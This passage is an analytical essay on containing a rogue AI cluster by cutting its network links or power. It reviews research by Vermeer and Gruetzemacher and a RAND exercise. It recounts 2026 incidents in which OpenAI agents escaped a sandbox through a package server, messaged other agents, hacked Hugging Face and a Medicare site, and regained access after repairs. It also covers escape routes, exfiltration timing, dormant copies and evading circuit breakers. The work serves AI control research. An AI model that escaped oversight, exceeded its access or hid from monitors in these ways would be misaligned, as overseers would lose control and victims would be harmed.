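Opderbeck also finds the *Tallinn Manual* contradictory. He reads its definitions as leaving cables on the high seas unprotected, but under one of its comments, a neutral owner's nationality protects them. The contradiction may be smaller than he suggests, because the definition he quotes includes equipment of neutral nationality outside enemy territory.

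A state with a powerful navy might ignore all of this. Opderbeck concedes that such a state can act at sea without real consequences, and cites the US seizure of ships that carried Venezuelan oil. But a broken cable takes much longer to restore than one switched off at a landing station, so a government would have little reason to cut a cable at sea unless it had failed to get the cable disconnected at the far end.

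## Whether cutting links would stop a rogue AI

According to a study from RAND, a US policy research organisation, the United States would probably have no reliable way to stop an AI system that had already copied itself around the world. A cluster at the end of a few cables is a much easier target because a handful of people could disconnect it, but they would first have to know that something was wrong. In one incident in 2026, OpenAI took nine days to find out what its AI agents had done, and in another it may have taken nearly eight weeks.

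### Shutting down the whole internet

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, defines a rogue AI as a system that operates outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend. He considers only the worst cases, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and threatens catastrophe for people in general and for the US government. He looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone. One is a worldwide internet shutdown, meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from working together. He examines three ways to do it.

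One way is for the largest networks, called Tier 1 providers, to withdraw their BGP routes all at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable. These providers can reach the entire internet by exchanging traffic with each other for free. For this to work, the US government would have to take control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and the companies would have to be able to stop routing quickly. The AI would also have to be unable to set up fast new routes through smaller networks.

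Vermeer doubts that the government could gain that control, because many of the providers are outside the United States and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. He thinks it even less likely that a highly capable AI would fail to find other routes. Network operators also monitor routing closely, and their systems might automatically reverse such a large change.

He also considers BGPSec, which lets networks check whether a routing update is genuine. It relies on certificates that trace back to five regional registries, so whoever controlled the registries could make networks reject each other's routes. But few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of companies that had joined a routing-security scheme, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

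Another way is to disable the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers DNS a more practical target than BGP. However, many other servers store earlier answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI could also avoid lookups by keeping its own list of numerical addresses. People rely on names much more than software does, so this shutdown might harm the people fighting the AI more than it harms the AI.

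The third way is to send teams to physically disconnect cable landing stations and internet exchange points, the buildings where many networks connect to one another. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, but a few carry a large share of the traffic. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the world's traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites, companies' private links and connections within countries. Vermeer thinks a complete physical disconnection would be impossible in any useful time because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

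Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's other options are no more promising. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space can damage electronics on the ground, but covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. He thinks specialised AI that hunts the rogue system is more likely to work, but nobody has built it.

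### Why one cluster is different

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as splitting a network into isolated parts or cutting the power to a data centre, but he doesn't reject them. When discussing nuclear explosions, he notes that authorities who could identify specific targets might do better to cut the power to a group of data centres. His pessimism is therefore about an AI with no single location, unlike a rogue cluster, which has one at least at first.

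| Method | Obstacles to a worldwide shutdown | Use against one remote cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Nearly all Tier 1 providers, in several countries, must act together | The gateway company or a few upstream providers could do it |
| Disabling DNS | Stored answers and numerical addresses still work | Little, for the same reasons |
| Disconnecting exchange points and landing stations | Hundreds of sites, plus private links and satellites | A few landing stations, plus any dishes or mobile connections |

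Two of his doubts also apply to a single cluster. A capable AI might find a route that nobody thought to block, and it would keep running on its servers after they were disconnected.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts possible responses into three classes by how disruptive they would be. Class 0 covers local measures, up to isolating a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres or large parts of a network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure. It could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he would accept it only to prevent something even worse.

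He expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. If he is right, isolating a cluster could be enough while the AI is still in one building, but much less useful as soon as it leaves.

The two works aren't independent, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and relies on it for several points. Both base their conclusions on how networks and AI systems work, since nobody has tried any of these measures on a rogue AI.

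### The containment argument

The case for containing a rogue cluster by cutting its links has five premises:

1. People learn that the cluster has gone rogue, and they know where it is.
2. They know all its links to the outside world.
3. For every link, someone who can cut it is willing to.
4. They cut the links before the cluster does irreversible harm.
5. Nothing essential to the AI's activity continues elsewhere.

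If all five are true, the cut ends the AI's influence on the rest of the world. People in the host country may still be at risk, because a cluster that has lost only its international links can still reach computers on the domestic network.

The argument could fail even if each premise is quite likely. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. The 90% is an illustration, since there is no good data for estimating any of these chances.

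### How long OpenAI took to notice

The best recent evidence on the first premise comes from two incidents involving agents that were part of OpenAI's own research and testing. They show that a developer can be slow to notice a problem, but they are not evidence of how AI in an isolated data centre would behave.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on virtual computers that should have had no internet access. Some of the agents got online anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July the company announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI got in touch that day, apparently unaware of its role.

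On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It replied that it already had. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes this exchange, on 20 July, as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI's monitoring had found the agents, but OpenAI connected them to the attack only after talking to the victim, Hugging Face.

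An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, about seven weeks before the alert, when an agent used the internet without permission and left messages for other agents. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these signs were.

The second incident happened on 18 June, US time, while an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The agent got around the blocks on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

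OpenAI alerted the Australian agency in charge of the website on 10 September, through an email address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
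| OpenAI told the victim | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to OpenAI's knowledge | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| Time from access to notification | About 10 days | 84 days |

Part of the Australian delay was deliberate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first, but now thought it better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

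These delays are a serious problem for the containment argument because OpenAI ran the agents itself, could read the reasoning they wrote down, and had a security team. A foreign government suspicious of a remote cluster might have none of these advantages.

On the other hand, OpenAI wasn't looking for this behaviour until July, and it has since improved its monitoring. The week before Kwon appeared at the Australian inquiry, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of records, using around 7,000 AI chips. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. The review should make OpenAI better at recognising such behaviour, but it seems to have missed a lot, given how many organisations it informed.

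The two incidents also suggest that how soon an attack is discovered depends on the kind of harm it does. Hugging Face noticed a large-scale break-in to its systems within days, before OpenAI knew that its agents were the source. Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed an agent that read a few files. A rogue cluster that caused obvious damage would probably be discovered much sooner than one that worked quietly, though its victims might still not know where the attack came from.

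### Acting before anyone knows who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise that tested how officials might respond to an attack from an unknown source. Participants played the US president's senior advisers on national security. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

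The response participants wanted depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both, so a wrong guess might have ruled out the response they needed.

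However, participants thought a few steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. This supports the containment argument, because officials may not have to be sure a data centre is compromised before they disconnect it. Disconnecting one data centre by mistake also does far less damage than a mistaken national shutdown.

That reasoning works best for data centres in the United States. If the suspect building is in another country, the United States has to ask that country's government for help or act without its consent. Which it prefers will depend on whether it blames that government for the attack, so responsibility matters again.

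The exercise is limited evidence. Of its 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and only 17 were current or former government officials. The scenario also gave them the answer after a week, so the exercise can't show how long a real investigation would take. Participants thought the United States had neither a plan for such an attack nor the means to carry one out.

### Finding every link

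The second premise failed at OpenAI in July, on systems the company had built itself. The agents' virtual computers had no internet connection, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. That server had limited internet access so it could download the packages, and the agents found a way to make it pass on their requests. OpenAI knew about the server's connection but had not treated it as a way out for the agents.

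OpenAI then tried to close the gap without fully understanding it. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team blocked a route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. By 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the server as rebuilt, the agents had found another way through the same machine and were back on the internet.

A remote cluster could have similar overlooked connections. A company that maintains the cooling system might have its own line into the building, or a neighbouring office might share part of the network. The AI could also reach the internet through a satellite dish, a mobile SIM card or a user exempt from a national shutdown.

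Cutting the power to the servers would end the cluster's use of every link, even those nobody knew about, so people wouldn't need a complete list. But large data centres usually have backup batteries and generators, so switching off the supply from outside may not be enough. Someone would probably have to go in and shut the servers down, or persuade the operator's staff to do it.

Even if nobody can enter the site, a remote location helps somewhat because it has fewer cables to check than a large, well-connected city. A shutdown at the national gateway may also cut links that investigators have missed.

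### Finding someone willing to cut

The people who control a cluster's links may not believe the evidence, or they may profit from the cluster. Their government may also be protecting it. Gruetzemacher expects measures against an AI that resists control to be politically difficult, and each stronger step to need approval from a higher level of government. Participants in the RAND exercise also pointed out that officials would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the affected systems.

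A worldwide shutdown needs almost everyone to agree. A single link is much easier to cut, because the gateway company, the landing station's operator and the upstream provider can each disconnect it even if the others refuse.

This advantage shrinks as the number of links grows. Suppose three parties can cut each link, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to do so. With a single link, the chance that at least one party agrees is 88%. The chance that at least one party agrees for every link falls to 67% with three links and 26% with ten.

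Real decisions aren't independent, because a government can order every company under its control to make the cut, or forbid them all from making it. The upstream provider abroad is therefore especially valuable, since it may be under a different government and, like McColo's providers, may act without an official order.

People could also agree on the cut in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit breakers", automatic measures that disconnect systems first and let people investigate afterwards. He compares them to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. If a circuit breaker fails or someone tampers with it, it should leave the systems disconnected. He thinks governments and companies could introduce such measures now with fairly little political difficulty.

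He recommends them mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene. For an AI that works against its controllers, he prefers deliberate steps that stay in place until people verify that undoing them is safe. One reason for caution is that a false alarm could shut down services that many people need.

That reason is much weaker for one data centre. A false alarm there would cost the owner some revenue and inconvenience its customers, so an automatic cut seems reasonable even if the AI might be hostile. The bigger difficulty is choosing the trigger. An AI trying to avoid disconnection could keep its traffic below any limit it knew about, so a circuit breaker would work better against a sudden failure than against an AI that planned ahead.

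### Cutting in time

At Hugging Face, eight days passed between the first break-in and OpenAI's security alert, and another day passed before OpenAI realized the two were related. The main part of Egypt's and Afghanistan's national internet cuts took about 20 minutes, which is less than 0.2% of nine days. Cutting a link faster would therefore save almost no time unless people also noticed the problem much sooner.

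Copying the one-terabyte model would take longer than the nine days only if the link were slower than about 10 Mbit/s. For a delay of 55 days, as may have happened in the Medicare case, the limit would be about 1.7 Mbit/s. Hardly any data centre with customers abroad could operate on a link that slow. At 100 Mbit/s, people would have less than a day to get from the first suspicion to cutting the link.

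Thin links therefore don't delay the copy long enough if people respond as slowly as OpenAI did in 2026, but they are useful if people can respond within hours. On a 48 Mbit/s link, for example, the copy takes 46 hours, and a team watching the link closely might well cut it before the copy finished.

Other kinds of harm can be faster. In Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. A cluster that attacked a hospital or a power company at that speed might do serious damage before the victim could call anyone.

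The obvious response is to disconnect the cluster on suspicion and investigate afterwards. OpenAI could have done something similar in July, but it resumed its tests after the repairs, before it understood how the agents had been communicating and getting online. Keeping the agents switched off for a few more weeks would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and the main drawback would have been a delay to OpenAI's research.

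Victims can also protect themselves before anyone finds the source, as Hugging Face did, but this protects only one victim at a time. After 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

### Copies elsewhere

The last premise fails if the AI is already running somewhere else. In rogue replication, an AI copies itself to machines outside its developers' control and keeps running there. Vermeer cites Clymer, Wijk and Barnes's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) as one source for scenarios in which an AI spreads over the internet and coordinates its copies. In such a scenario, disconnecting the original cluster would leave the copies online.

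Gruetzemacher identifies a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a cut could still be decisive. During this window, a capable AI has begun to operate independently, but it still depends on machines and networks that people can identify, and it has no backup elsewhere. Once the window closes, the AI may become a large population of copies on cloud servers and ordinary people's devices. Even if each copy is fairly weak, they could be very hard to remove because they are numerous and adapt.

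A cut can also appear to work when it hasn't. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. An AI that expected to be disconnected might leave inactive copies elsewhere, ready to restart when the restrictions ended. Reconnecting everything without finding those copies would bring the threat back, and the AI might have learned from its failure.

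An escaped copy would still need powerful chips to run on, and a remote cluster might contain most of the chips the AI controls. Gruetzemacher accepts that a model restarted across scattered consumer devices could be extremely slow. Disconnecting the cluster could therefore make the AI much weaker even if some copies had escaped. But it would help much less if the copies could rent or steal access to another large data centre, or if the same model were already available abroad.

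A thin link can also help investigators work out whether a copy of the AI has left. A 48 Mbit/s link can send at most about 518 GB a day, so a complete one-terabyte model can't leave over it in the first day. If the provider at the far end has kept a reliable record of all the data sent, and the total is smaller than the model's files, investigators can rule out a full copy by that route, but not a compressed version, a smaller model, or instructions for a model already running elsewhere. The record would also have to be stored where the AI couldn't alter it.

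If copies have escaped, someone has to find them. Vermeer suggests using AI for this too. One proposed system would spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue AI. Another would occupy computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralising a rogue AI than for initially containing it, because they wouldn't immediately cut off anything it depends on.

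Vermeer worries that an AI built to hunt a rogue AI might need so much independence to win that people would lose control of it too. Its one big advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever computing power it could find. We can only guess whether that would be enough until someone builds and tests such a system.

The only sure way Gruetzemacher knows to prevent a contained AI from returning is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. He doubts that people would accept this after a shutdown of the networks that everyone uses, and Afghanistan's government ended its own shutdown after two days. A single data centre could stay offline for months or permanently. Investigators could use that time to search its servers for signs that a copy had been sent abroad, and its owner could replace the machines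 before anyone reconnected the building.
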